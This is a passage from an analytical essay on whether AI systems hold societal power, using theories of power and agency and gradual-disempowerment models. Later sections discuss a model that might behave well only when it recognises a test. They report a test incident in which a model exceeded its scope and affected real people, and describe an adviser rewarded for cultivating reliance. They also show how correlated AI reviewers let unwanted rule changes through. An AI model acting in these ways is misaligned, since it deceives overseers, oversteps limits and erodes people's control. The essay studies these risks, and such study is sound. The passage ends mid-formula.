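- Decisional: it narrows or settles a choice, as when hiring software determines which candidates a manager ever sees.
- Implementation: it carries out an action without a person's approval, such as deleting a post.
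- Coordination: it arranges what many people do at once, as a navigation app does with traffic.
- Norm-setting: it changes what people regard as good or normal behaviour. Job applicants who rewrite their CVs to satisfy a screening program are adapting to such a norm.

Finally, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish five kinds of power, which people, states, companies and AI systems can all hold in different amounts. Economic power is the ability to give or withhold resources. Epistemic power is control over information and what counts as fact, while narrative power is the ability to shape how people interpret facts. Authoritative power depends on others accepting someone's right to command, and physical power depends on force or control of physical space. A state has courts and an army, while a company has capital and can set prices. They credit AI with some power of every kind, including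 physical power through robots.

They think AI is strongest at present in epistemic and narrative power, and that its epistemic power strengthens its other kinds of power. A ministry that gets its evidence from an AI system will tend to set its agenda by that evidence, and an army that gets its targeting data from one will aim accordingly. The benefits office's system, for example, had epistemic power from the summary stage, when it selected what to put on the page, long before it had any authority to refuse a claim.

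### Six test cases

*The Digital Gorilla* seems to have drawn no published reply so far, but its criterion is definite enough to test on simple cases such as a traffic light. Drivers plan around the light, treat red as an order and can't ignore it without risking a fine or a crash, so it meets all three conditions. It also has two of the four qualities, because its timing reflects someone's judgement about which road matters more, and a city could not remove its lights without considerable disruption. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would presumably exclude it because it is neither opaque nor a product of collective intelligence. In that case, meeting the three conditions is not enough, and the paper needs to specify how many of the qualities a system must have, and to what degree.

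A credit score from the 1990s is harder to exclude. A lender in 1995 could turn down any applicant whose score, calculated by a formula from their borrowing record, fell below a cut-off. Borrowers arranged their finances to improve the score, and few could get a mortgage while ignoring it. The formula drew on many borrowers' records, contained a view of what makes a borrower trustworthy, and was a trade secret. Lenders had organised their work around the score. So it meets the criterion and has all four qualities.

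Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could accept this and date the fourth actor's arrival to the 1990s or earlier. They count credit-scoring models among the systems that hold power now. But they also argue that earlier technologies mainly amplified the power of existing actors, while contemporary AI wields power in its own right, and credit scoring doesn't fit that contrast. American law regulated credit scoring largely by placing duties on lenders and credit bureaus. Whether or not that worked well, it suggests that legislators can still regulate the companies around a system that meets the criterion.

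The exam formula is one of the paper's examples. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign A-level grades, on which universities base their offers. The algorithm relied on schools' past results and so marked down students from disadvantaged schools. Those students had to treat the grades as decisions, and had little hope of getting round them. But after a public outcry, the government abandoned the algorithm and went back to teachers' assessments.

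Students couldn't easily bypass the exam algorithm, but the government could, at least once keeping it became more politically damaging than dropping it. The criterion doesn't specify whose ability to bypass a system matters. If it only requires that the people affected can't easily bypass the system, almost any official form qualifies. If the owner must also be unable to bypass it easily, the exam algorithm was never a societal actor. Nor was another of the paper's examples, a recruitment tool that Amazon scrapped after discovering that it downgraded CVs containing the word "women's". The second reading is more demanding and more useful, because it makes actorhood depend on how much an organisation would lose by removing a system, which an auditor could try to estimate.

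The stock market also nearly meets the three conditions. Executives plan around their share price, treat a sharp fall as a judgment on their performance and can't opt out. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues exclude markets for lacking an organised centre, but think that each AI system has clear boundaries because of its specific algorithms, training data and deployment setting. But if fifty benefits offices use one vendor's model, each with its own instructions, it is unclear whether there is one actor or fifty, or whether the actor is the vendor. A system that ranks posts by what millions of users click on is also, in some respects, more like a market than a ministry.

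The paper accepts that there are many AI actors, just as there are many firms, but its tables show "AI" as a single player facing the state, companies and the public. Bryson (2026), in *notes for un global dialogue on ai*, lists a response to a United Nations consultation two years earlier under a title that states the opposite view, "AI Is Not a Unitary Actor".

The same mismatch between a class and its members appears with companies. Amazon meets the criterion, but a corner bakery does not, because its customers can go to another bakery. The bakery is still part of "Enterprises", one of the four societal actors, just as a lone claimant whom any office can ignore is still part of "People". The criterion applies to individual entities, but the four actors in the model are classes, and most of their members would fail it. So the fact that a few AI systems meet the criterion is not enough on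 its own to show that AI as a class belongs in the model.

The last case is a capable autonomous agent that nobody depends on. It might run on rented servers, earn money by writing software and pursue some goal of its own. Such an agent fails all three conditions. Someone who studies institutions may accept that result, because an entity that has no effect on how others behave isn't yet part of the structure of society. For someone worried about active loss of control, the result is bad, because the criterion detects only dependence and an agent can gain power in other ways. By the time others have to plan around the agent, it may be too late to stop it, and if it hides its activities, they can't plan around it at all.

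It can also miss ordinary influence. At the summary stage, the benefits officer regards the system's page as a summary, not a decision, and she can open the full file at any time. The system therefore fails the second condition and arguably the third, but what the page omits can still change her decision. This gap is surprising because the paper considers epistemic power one of AI's main strengths, and people who control what others see often don't need to issue anything that looks like a decision.

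### Where the comparison with companies fails

Companies are good evidence that an entity without a mind can be a centre of power. They are weaker evidence that AI systems are such entities, because software lacks much of what makes it practical to treat a company as an actor. A company has members, who put up the money and can vote to replace its directors. It owns assets, which a court can order it to hand over. It has officers who can sign a contract, answer a summons or go to prison.

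People have long complained that even this is not enough. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall a remark, usually credited to the English lawyer Lord Thurlow, that corporations have neither bodies to punish nor souls to condemn. Unlike a corporation, the benefits office's system has no bank account. If a tribunal found that it had wrongly refused a thousand claims, the office or the vendor would have to pay the money, send someone to the hearing and change the procedure.

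Harari draws the opposite conclusion from the absence of human members. Some countries recognise corporations, rivers or gods as legal persons, but human trustees decide whether a Hindu god in India brings a lawsuit, and human executives decide whether Alphabet buys another firm. In the talk that Digital Watch transcribed, Harari argued that AI systems will soon be able to make such decisions themselves, and could run a corporation without any executives or shareholders. On this view, an AI system would be more of an actor than a company is. That may be right about who makes the decision, but companies are tolerable partly because people inside them can object, resign or talk to a journalist, and because outsiders know whom to hold responsible. A company with nobody in it would be more independent than an ordinary one and have fewer of these checks.

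Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that the law recognised companies because others already treated them as actors, but the influence surely ran in both directions. A merchant could rely on a company's promise because a court would enforce it against the company's property. People's willingness to deal with the company was partly a result of its legal form, so it isn't wholly independent evidence that the company was already an actor. The same caution applies to AI. When a ministry's AI system refuses a claim, the claimant treats the refusal as a decision because it has the ministry's name at the top, and she would probably ignore the same words from a chatbot on her own phone.

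Another difficulty is how the paper sorts organisations that are neither states nor companies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues assign universities, charities and international bodies to one of the main actors according to who funds them and whom they answer to. A state-funded research laboratory, for example, may count as an extension of the state. By the same rule, the benefits office's system belongs to the state and Amazon's recruitment tool belonged to Amazon, so neither would count as a fourth actor.

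They could answer that people can ask the laboratory's staff what they are doing, while nobody fully understands the AI system. That difference is real, but it shows only that the state has an extension it controls badly. Their own discussion of humanoid robots also supports seeing AI as an instrument of human power. They write that even robots that can do very little may shift control away from frontline institutions to the system's "designers, maintainers, and update pipeline". The designers and maintainers are people, most of them presumably at technology companies, so this describes one group of people gaining power over another.

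Runciman warns that the more states and corporations resemble people, the more carefully we should look for the differences, because otherwise "we risk letting them off the hook" for their choices. The warning applies to AI, where we risk excusing the people behind the system as well. *Beyond Tools and Persons* reports this second risk as a standing objection to legal personhood for AI, but it also has some force against looser talk of AI actors.

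### Authority on loan

Governments get their authority from constitutions and elections, and companies get much of theirs from customers, contracts and shareholders. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that AI has no authority of its own, and that people and institutions lend it authority by deferring to its outputs, usually because the system appears neutral and efficient. They call this "delegated procedural legitimacy" and compare it with Weber's account of modern officials, whose authority comes from rules rather than personal standing. Weber's officials worked within institutions that could hold them to account, but an AI system may not.

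In the claim that "we delegate our judgment" to AI, it matters who "we" are. In *The Handover*, Runciman describes an undifferentiated "we" as having willingly handed control to states. A reviewer in the New Statesman (2023) asked whether that "we" included the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism. The stakes are far smaller at a benefits office that uses AI, but there too the managers did the delegating and the claimants had no say. The claimants obey the system, but their obedience isn't enough to make it legitimate.

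Someone who holds the instrumental view could take AI's borrowed authority as support for it. If people and institutions supply all of that authority, the power is theirs and the system is their means of using it. Those who see AI as an actor must reply that a borrower can still become a centre of power. A central bank gets its authority from a legislature, yet few people think of an independent central bank as the legislature's tool, because overruling it would be difficult and damaging. The comparison works for an AI system only if taking its authority back would be similarly damaging. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third condition of the criterion, read in terms of what the owner would lose.

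Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think that borrowed authority is fragile. After a scandal, a state can hold public hearings and a company can replace its leaders. But AI systems, they write, "have no voice to explain", cannot promise to reform and depend on people to rebuild trust, so one conspicuous failure may destroy that trust. Their examples are the hospital algorithm, the exam formula, Amazon's recruitment tool and a British system for detecting benefit fraud, which flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. The British system is a poor example of fragility because, although the Department for Work and Pensions paused parts of it after public criticism, its underlying logic is still in use, according to the paper.

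Those four systems produced scores, rankings, grades or flags, and none was built to hold a conversation. A language model in the same position could give a refused claimant its reasons in writing, answer her questions and apologise. Harari even predicts that AI will take over everything made of words, including the law. So the claim that AI has no voice, taken literally, was true of older systems but is false of many that offices can buy now.

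A narrower version of it may still hold. Reasons help a claimant only if they are the ones that produced the decision. A system might cite the 200 metres she walked at her assessment when a missing form actually decided the outcome. Human officers do this too, sometimes without realising it. But a tribunal could have the system decide the same file again with the form included, and then with a different walking distance, to see which change altered the result. It can't do that with an officer, who will remember the case. An AI system's stated reasons could therefore be easier to check than a person's, if the office kept the version that made the decision and the vendor let outsiders run it.

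Promising reform is harder than giving reasons. Suppose the system admits it misjudged a claimant whose condition fluctuates, and promises to treat such cases differently. The promise matters only if the same system can affect how the office decides later claims. It may have no record of the exchange the next day, and the vendor may replace it within months. A company's promises still hold after the person who made them leaves, because the law binds the company. The system isn't bound in that way, and it has no money or position to lose if it breaks a promise.

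Companies also depend on people to speak and act for them, such as the spokesperson who writes an apology and the managers who carry out a reform. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count those people as part of the company, but they count the engineers who repair an AI system as outsiders. If they counted the engineers as part of the AI actor, it could explain itself and reform as well as any company, but it would also closely resemble a department of the vendor.

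Fluent systems may have the opposite problem from the one the paper describes. An office could win back public trust with prompt, courteous and well-argued letters while still refusing the same people. The system's authority would then be more secure than it should be. Engineers could also enable the system to keep promises, which it cannot do now, by giving it a lasting record of them and permission to revise the office's guidance to match. It could then correct its own mistakes without waiting for a manager, and it would also have more influence over the rule.

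## Whether something can hold power without wanting anything

The actor view attributes power to some AI systems without assuming that they want anything. Whether that makes sense depends on what power is, which theorists disagree about. A bank's fraud-detection model is a useful test case because almost nobody thinks it wants anything.

Suppose the model scores every payment from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles past frauds. If a payment scores above 0.9, the bank's software freezes the account at once. Human investigators review payments that score between 0.6 and 0.9, starting with the highest. One Friday evening a customer sends money to a cousin abroad, the payment scores 0.93, and she loses access to her account until Monday.

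### Four theories and a frozen account

Bertrand Russell (1938), in *The Forms of Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects". On this definition the model has no power, because it intends nothing, while the bank has a good deal of power, because it meant to reduce its losses from fraud and did so. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes Max Weber's definition as a favourite among sociologists. It gives the same result, because it requires people to realise their own will, even against resistance.

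Russell's definition counts only intended effects. Nobody at the bank meant to cut off an innocent customer for a weekend, so, oddly, this effect doesn't count towards the bank's power over her. The definition also gives little help in dividing power between the bank and the vendor that built the model. Russell thought power was a quantity, but saw no exact way to compare people who achieve different things. If two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich, nobody can say which had more power. The same problem arises here, because the bank wants smaller losses, the vendor wants sales, and both succeed.

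The political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, relied on a comparison instead of an intention. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A police officer who turns the traffic off its usual route does. Dahl measured the amount of power, M, by subtraction:

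M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a given way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A doesn't. Dahl imagined threatening to fail a student who did not read a certain book over the holidays. If the threat raises the chance that the student reads it from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100, M is 0.98.

The formula applies to the investigators' queue. Suppose they would close an account 70% of the time when its file has a high score, and 10% of the time when the same file doesn't. M is then 0.6. If they would close the same accounts with or without the high score, M is 0, however often they and the model agree. The benefits officer who follows 97% of recommendations could have an M of 0.6 or 0.

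Dahl's measure doesn't depend on what A intends. It even allows for negative power, as when a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably makes him go swimming instead. But Dahl limited the relation to people and human groupings such as offices and governments, mainly because that gave him enough to study. Anyone who wants to treat the fraud model as A only has to drop this restriction, but must then explain why a thunderstorm that empties a street has no power over the people in it.

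Dahl's critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that people also exercise power by keeping questions from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes added that the most effective power shapes what others want, so that no conflict arises. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) applies these ideas to AI, with the order of cases in an investigator's queue as one example. If the bank's model gives a new type of fraud a score of 0.5, no investigator sees it, though nobody at the bank chose to ignore it. The model can also change what people want. Customers may stop sending money abroad and come to regard this as ordinary caution, and investigators may learn to suspect whatever the model scores highly.

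Lukes treats power as a capacity, so the bank has it even on days when it freezes no accounts, and may have it without intending or noticing its effects. But he reserves power for individual or collective agents who can choose, so in his view the model has none, while the bank and the vendor have power even over a customer they have never heard of.

Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, objected that Lukes separates power too sharply from structural constraint, and so leaves out many unequal limits on people's freedom. Hayward judges a power relation by how far the people it affects can help reshape it. By that standard, whether the customers have a say in the 0.9 threshold matters more than whether the bank or the model froze the account. In their dialogue *Nobody to shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2008) still disagreed about cases where people are clearly constrained but no powerful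 actor seems responsible. The title echoes a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is evicting him, but learns that the tractor driver has orders from a bank, which has orders from somewhere else.

Michel Foucault's theory most readily allows for power without a will behind it. *The Subject and Power* (Foucault, 1982) describes the exercise of power as acting on other people's actions by structuring what they can do. The fraud model does this by making some payments easy and others risky, and customers adapt. Foucault also held that power works only on people who are free to respond. On this view, the freeze itself is closer to plain force because it leaves the customer no choice, while power operates through the habits of customers trying to avoid a freeze. The theory can be used to describe how a customer's options shrank, but not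 to identify whom she should complain to, because nearly everyone involved helps to structure those options, including the fraudsters whose past behaviour trained the model.

Tumin and Edelmann place power in the whole arrangement of data, models, staff routines and rules. They argue that AI has added "pre-emptive power", which works by acting on forecasts before anyone has made a visible decision. A forecast determines what happens to people when it triggers an automatic freeze, but has little force when it only appears in a report. Much of this looks like a faster version of the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described, though it does seem new that a bank can so easily neglect a whole class of cases without anyone wanting it to. Even so, Tumin and Edelmann ask which people set the system's objectives, chose its thresholds and answer for it when it goes wrong.

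The actor view therefore makes sense on a Foucauldian account of power, or on Dahl's if it is not restricted to people, but not on Russell's or Weber's. This part of the dispute is about what "power" means, so no discovery about AI will settle it.

### Influence without control

Part of the dispute is substantive, and a test helps to isolate it. The test is to change what one party wants or how it is designed, hold everything else fixed, and see how the outcome changes. The party has influence if the outcome changes at all, and it also has control if the outcome moves in whichever direction the party wants.

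A version of Dahl's subtraction can separate control from luck. Let C be the probability of an outcome when A wants it, minus its probability when A wants the opposite. A farmer who hopes for rain and gets it has a C of 0, because it would have rained anyway. If A wants nothing, C is undefined because there are no wishes to vary, but an observer can still measure A's influence by changing its design.

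A river can have enormous influence without wanting anything. If its course shifts by a mile, a port may close and farms may flood. If power requires outcomes to follow one's wishes, the river has none. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, discusses a different notion, on which power is essentially the ability to restrict outcomes by one's own action. A river restricts outcomes too, so that definition excludes it only if "one's own action" already presupposes an actor. The engineers who run a dam upstream meet the stricter, wish-based definition, because the water level follows their wishes within the dam's limits.

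A formula that raises pensions each year in line with inflation has a more political kind of influence. If the legislature switches from a price index that rises 3% a year to one that rises 2%, pensions after twenty years will be about 18% lower than they would have been. The formula wants nothing, so control lies with whoever can amend it, but perhaps nobody can. If repeal would bring down any government that tried it, the formula will keep setting pensions even if today's ministers change their minds and the legislators who passed it are dead.

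A loyal minister who decides what information reaches the head of government has some control over the government's decisions, even if she wants only what her leader wants and has never misused her position. If she came to want a war, she could make one more likely by passing on every report of a border incident and holding back every peace offer. She already has this capacity, and only her loyalty keeps her from using it. The leader's own control is hard to test, because the government's decisions follow the leader's wishes, but those wishes depend on what the minister has let through.

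Dahl describes a company where the president announces each new policy and the senior staff comply. An investigator then finds that the head of sales first proposed each policy to the president. A record of who took each position first would also help with the minister, though she could still have steered by leaving things out.

The fraud model falls somewhere between the formula and the minister. The bank controls roughly how many accounts the model freezes, because it can raise the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. It has much less control over which accounts are frozen, and depends for that on the vendor, which could retrain the model on corrected examples of harmless payments to relatives. The vendor would control wrongful freezes if retraining reduced them as intended, but it would have little more than influence if it couldn't detect them or if every correction produced new mistakes elsewhere.

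All this assumes that the model has no aims of its own. A more capable system might acquire an aim in training that its vendor didn't intend, and might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Retraining could then fail to change its behaviour outside tests, and outcomes would follow the system's aim instead of the vendor's. The vendor would still have the right to retrain the system, just as the leader has the right to dismiss the minister, but the system would lack the minister's loyalty.

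### Whether current systems have aims

Functional accounts of agency treat an aim as something that explains how a system behaves, whether or not the system feels anything. In the best-known account, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict a system: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance, and argued that a system whose behavior can be predicted this way reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires, in the only sense worth asking about. For example, most people playing against a chess program do better to assume that it wants to win than to study its circuits.

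The stance doesn't help us predict what the fraud model will do. We can predict its behaviour by knowing that it gives high scores to payments that resemble past frauds. Assuming that it wants to catch thieves makes our predictions worse, because something that wanted to catch thieves might ask about the cousin. The stance does help with a coding agent, which tries a second method when the first fails, and then a third. An observer who knows the agent's task can predict that it will keep looking for a method that works, even if the observer can't list the methods in advance.

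Christian List's definition of an agent in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) also covers a system's internal states. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. List thinks that firms, courts and states are literally agents on this definition, because nobody can make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and that electronic systems could be agents too. The fraud model plausibly has states of the first kind, which encode features of each payment, but no obvious states of the second kind. The engineers' training procedure reduced the model's errors, but the finished model only computes a score. An AI agent working from a written goal does have something that plays the role of the second kind of state, at least until the task ends.

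Critics reject this way of ascribing aims. Fourie (2026) sets out several of their arguments in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Manuel Velasquez held that only conscious minds literally have intentions, so people who speak of a company's intentions are treating it as if it had them. Enactivists, who ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves, require that an agent set itself apart from its surroundings and have norms that come from what it needs to survive. Barandiaran and Almendros concluded on those grounds in 2025 that current large language models are not agents.

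These objections matter much more for whether an AI can be blamed than for whether it has control. A chess program can beat a person whether or not it literally wants to win. In the test above, a stable tendency to bring about some outcome by any available means can replace a wish, because an experimenter can change the tendency and see whether the outcome changes too.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from the University of Michigan that they updated in July 2026, avoid a single cut-off. They describe agency by seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

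- representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available actions
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- attaching an expected value to each action
- choosing and starting an action
- planning over time and monitoring progress
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this without much outside control.

A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef. It scores low on this list but still counts as an agent of a sort, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when it finds dust. Systems that only predict and classify usually do not count because they take no action. By that standard, the vacuum cleaner has more agency than a fraud model whose output can cut off thousands of people.

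Chai and Railton also observe that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, names the destination, and the taxi works out the route. Agency in general does not require final goals to come from someone else, since people and animals revise their own.

Fourie's typology sorts the kinds of agency a system might have by three distinctions (moral or legal, individual or collective, human or non-human), which give eight combinations. Three are conventional, such as the agency of a company that signs contracts in its own name. Three are contested, including the moral responsibility of a nation. The last two are controversial. They cover individual, non-human agents of the moral or legal kind, and a single AI system would belong here.

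Fourie considers it unlikely that any AI system qualifies as a moral agent, and treats legal agency separately. Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own acts. It takes more than legal personhood, since a newborn is a legal person but can't sign a lease. Fourie suggests considering legal agency for systems whose persistent behaviour nobody can trace to a particular human decision, while developers and owners remain responsible too.

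Separating the legal question from the moral one is useful, but neither shows how much power something has. The fraud model is not a moral or legal agent, yet it affects more people than most moral or legal agents do. Teams of AI agents are also hard to classify. They would count as collective and non-human, like companies and states, but they have no charter or members' meeting to hold them together.

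### How far developers can rule out unwanted aims

Some aims come from neither the vendor nor the user. Fourie discusses instrumental goals, which nobody assigned but which are useful for an assigned task. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a security exercise on Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

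Fourie treats the incident as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals. On that reading, the testers set the final aim and the model found its own means, as an overzealous official might. The incident is evidence of agency and imperfect control, but weak evidence that the model wanted something other than what its testers had asked for.

Developers worry more about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims they did not intend, and most of all about misalignment they haven't noticed. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both unknown to the company and pervasive, rather than limited to particular contexts. The company offered four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the specific training these models had received, and an assessment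 of the models themselves. It rated such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

Four modest reasons support a strong conclusion better if no single mistake could undermine them all. Suppose, for illustration, that each reason cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Together they cut the odds by a factor of 81 if they are independent, but by a factor closer to 3 if one mistake would undermine all four. The obvious candidate for such a mistake is failing to notice that the model recognises when people are testing it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that this recognition may be more common than it believes.

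In October, three METR researchers examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

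The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut passages. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If anything, this veto makes their criticism more credible, since any pressure would have been towards a kinder verdict.

The paper's finding leaves open whether something can hold power without wanting anything. The paper did not find that the models have hidden aims of their own. But if limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, that reason will weaken as models improve. A vendor that says it controls its model because it can retrain it also assumes that it would notice when retraining was necessary.

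### Agency and position

How much agency a system has is separate from how much an institution depends on it, so the two can be shown as the axes of a grid. A system is central if others must plan around its outputs, a criterion similar to that of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, and peripheral if they can ignore it.

| | Peripheral position | Central position |
|---|---|---|
| **Low agency** | A robot vacuum cleaner; a spelling checker | The bank's fraud model; the pension formula |
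| **High agency** | A coding agent confined to a laboratory | An agent that settles benefit claims and drafts the guidance for later ones |

Margaryan and Shalizi deny that AI systems have forethought or goals. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues address a separate question, whether AI systems hold power. Many of their examples, such as fraud detection and the British exam formula, are systems that hold power without having aims. One can accept that the fraud model has no aims and also that the bank's customers have to organise their lives around it. Harari's knife that chooses what to cut would have aims, but might or might not hold power.

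*Agency and structure* (Dowding, 2008) makes a similar point about power in general. Explanations that stress structures and those that stress agents can describe the same world without contradicting each other, and the choice between them depends on the question and on whom the speaker wants to hold responsible. If ten banks freeze the same kind of account in the same week, a customer who wants her account back needs the name of someone at her bank, while a regulator who wants to know why it happened will learn more from the model all ten banks bought.

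The two views compete directly in the bottom-right cell, because a system there has both a position that others can't ignore and aims, at least in the functional sense, that could diverge from its owner's. Researchers who fear that AI systems will seize power also watch the bottom-left cell, since an agent there could acquire such a position later.

Systems can move between cells without anyone deciding to move them. A bank moves a model to the right when its staff stop reviewing the model's flags. A vendor can move one down by replacing a scoring model with an agent under the same contract and product name. The bank's risk committee would probably examine the first change, because it alters a procedure, but might hear of the second only as a routine update.

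## How delegation could shift influence over rules to AI systems

A bank's risk committee gives up very little influence when it overlooks one software update. Some writers argue that such lapses add up, and that institutions could hand AI systems much of their influence over rules without ever deciding to, even if the systems don't seek power.

### Ministers and oil states

*AI, the Shadow Prince* (2026), an essay whose author also argues for treating AI as a fourth societal actor, starts from Niccolò Machiavelli's advice on choosing ministers. It reads this advice as a warning that rulers who rely on other people's intellect eventually lose their own ability to act, because power goes to whoever writes the rules, filters the information and carries out the ruler's will. Governments now use AI to sort through what voters say and to draft legislation, and judges use it to summarise case law.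 They do so voluntarily because it is easier, and power moves "through a thousand small delegations of authority".

Machiavelli's own text fits this less neatly. In *The Prince* he wrote that a ruler without good judgement might be well governed for a time by one very prudent adviser, but that such an adviser would soon take the state from him. He told princes to distrust ministers who thought more of themselves than of the prince, and to keep good ones loyal with honours and wealth. In both cases the danger is the minister's ambition. The essay's AI minister has none, so it has no motive for a coup, but a ruler also can't buy its loyalty. The essay presents this as more frightening than a conscious machine, because people can't appeal to the system's sympathy or self-interest. But a minister without ambition is dangerous only if its advice can diverge from what the ruler wants for some other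 reason.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. That dependence weakens if AI systems produce most of the wealth and do most of this work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with oil states, whose governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much and so have less reason to bargain with them. Norway is one exception. It was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions seem to matter a good deal.

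They expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is, while people keep formal sovereignty. The essay explains why a busy official would hand over a task, and the paper explains why the state might later have little reason to take it back.

### The argument in outline

Put together, the two sources support an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

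1. Making a rule involves several steps. Someone chooses the issue, drafts a text, interprets it, applies it to cases and evaluates the results. Institutions delegate these steps to AI because doing so is easier or because their competitors do it.
2. Whoever carries out a step has some influence over the rule's content.
3. The steps reinforce one another, so delegating one makes the system's influence at the others greater.
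4. Taking a step back becomes more costly over time, because people lose the necessary skills and alternatives disappear.
5. Influence over rules therefore builds up in AI systems, although nobody decides to transfer it.

In the benefits office, convenience is enough to support the first premise, because an officer with forty files a day has good reason to welcome a one-page summary. Competition matters more for companies and armies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and their work also reflects different values from the work of people alone, those values will spread too, though nobody chose them.

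The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still have to sign off.

How much influence an AI system gains over rules depends on which step it handles and on the people around it. In an office that handles claims, a system that sorts complaints affects which problems managers consider. One that evaluates the office's guidance affects what counts as success. If it measures cost per claim but not the hardship of people wrongly refused, later revisions will tend to favour low cost. But a system that drafts the guidance has hardly any influence if a careful editor would rewrite the draft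 anyway.

Without the third premise, the argument would only add up the system's influence at each step. In the office, each step also affects the others, because the system drafts new guidance from decisions that are mostly its own, and that guidance then governs the next round of decisions. If the system also evaluates the guidance, it might count a fall in appeals as an improvement when refused claimants have in fact given up. A slight tendency in the early decisions could then produce results that are later taken as evidence that the tendency was right.

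People's habits can reinforce delegation too. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who gets advice from an AI system again and again. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In the next round it becomes

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If both stay constant, ε settles at η/(η + δ). With η at 0.04 and δ at 0.01, the person ends up following 80% of the advice, whatever share they followed at first.

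Oberman then asks which strategy is best for an adviser that is rewarded whenever the person approves. The adviser should simply answer in short relationships, but it gains more by cultivating reliance in longer ones. In one worked example, cultivating reliance becomes the better strategy once a session reaches sixteen rounds. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes this incentive, and capping its influence limits how much control the person can lose, but neither restores control already lost. Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, as a good benefits officer might.

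For the fourth premise, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which institutions come to see human deliberation as a bottleneck and delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose their expertise and eventually can't contest the decisions at all. The scenario shows how delegation could become impossible to reverse, but it doesn't give evidence that this will happen.

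### What two reviews let through

An illustration with invented figures shows how influence could build up even in an office that checks its system's work. Suppose the system drafts a revision of the guidance every year, and each draft contains 25 unwanted changes, meaning changes that the legislature would reject if it understood them. One might drop an exception for fluctuating conditions. Two reviewers check the draft, and each catches 60% of these changes. If they make their mistakes independently, the share that both miss is

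0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

and 4 of the 25 changes get through. To save money, the office then has the same AI model do both reviews. On its own, the second review would still catch 60% of the changes, but they are mostly the ones the first review caught, and it finds only 10% of what the first missed. The share that gets through is now

0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

or 9 changes a year. Over ten annual revisions, 90 unwanted changes enter the guidance instead of 40. Neither review has become less accurate, and the office's records still show two reviews of every draft.

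Reviewers also compare each new draft with a text that includes the earlier changes that got through. Suppose the guidance grants the allowance to anyone who can't walk 200 metres, and each year's revision cuts that distance by 5%. No single cut is larger than 10 metres, but after ten years only people who can't walk about 120 metres qualify. Random errors would mostly cancel out, so this kind of drift requires a consistent bias, which a model might have if it learned from the decisions of an office under pressure to save money.

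How much reviews by AI models overlap is an empirical question. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that applies here. If two reviewers each miss a share p of the changes, both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p)

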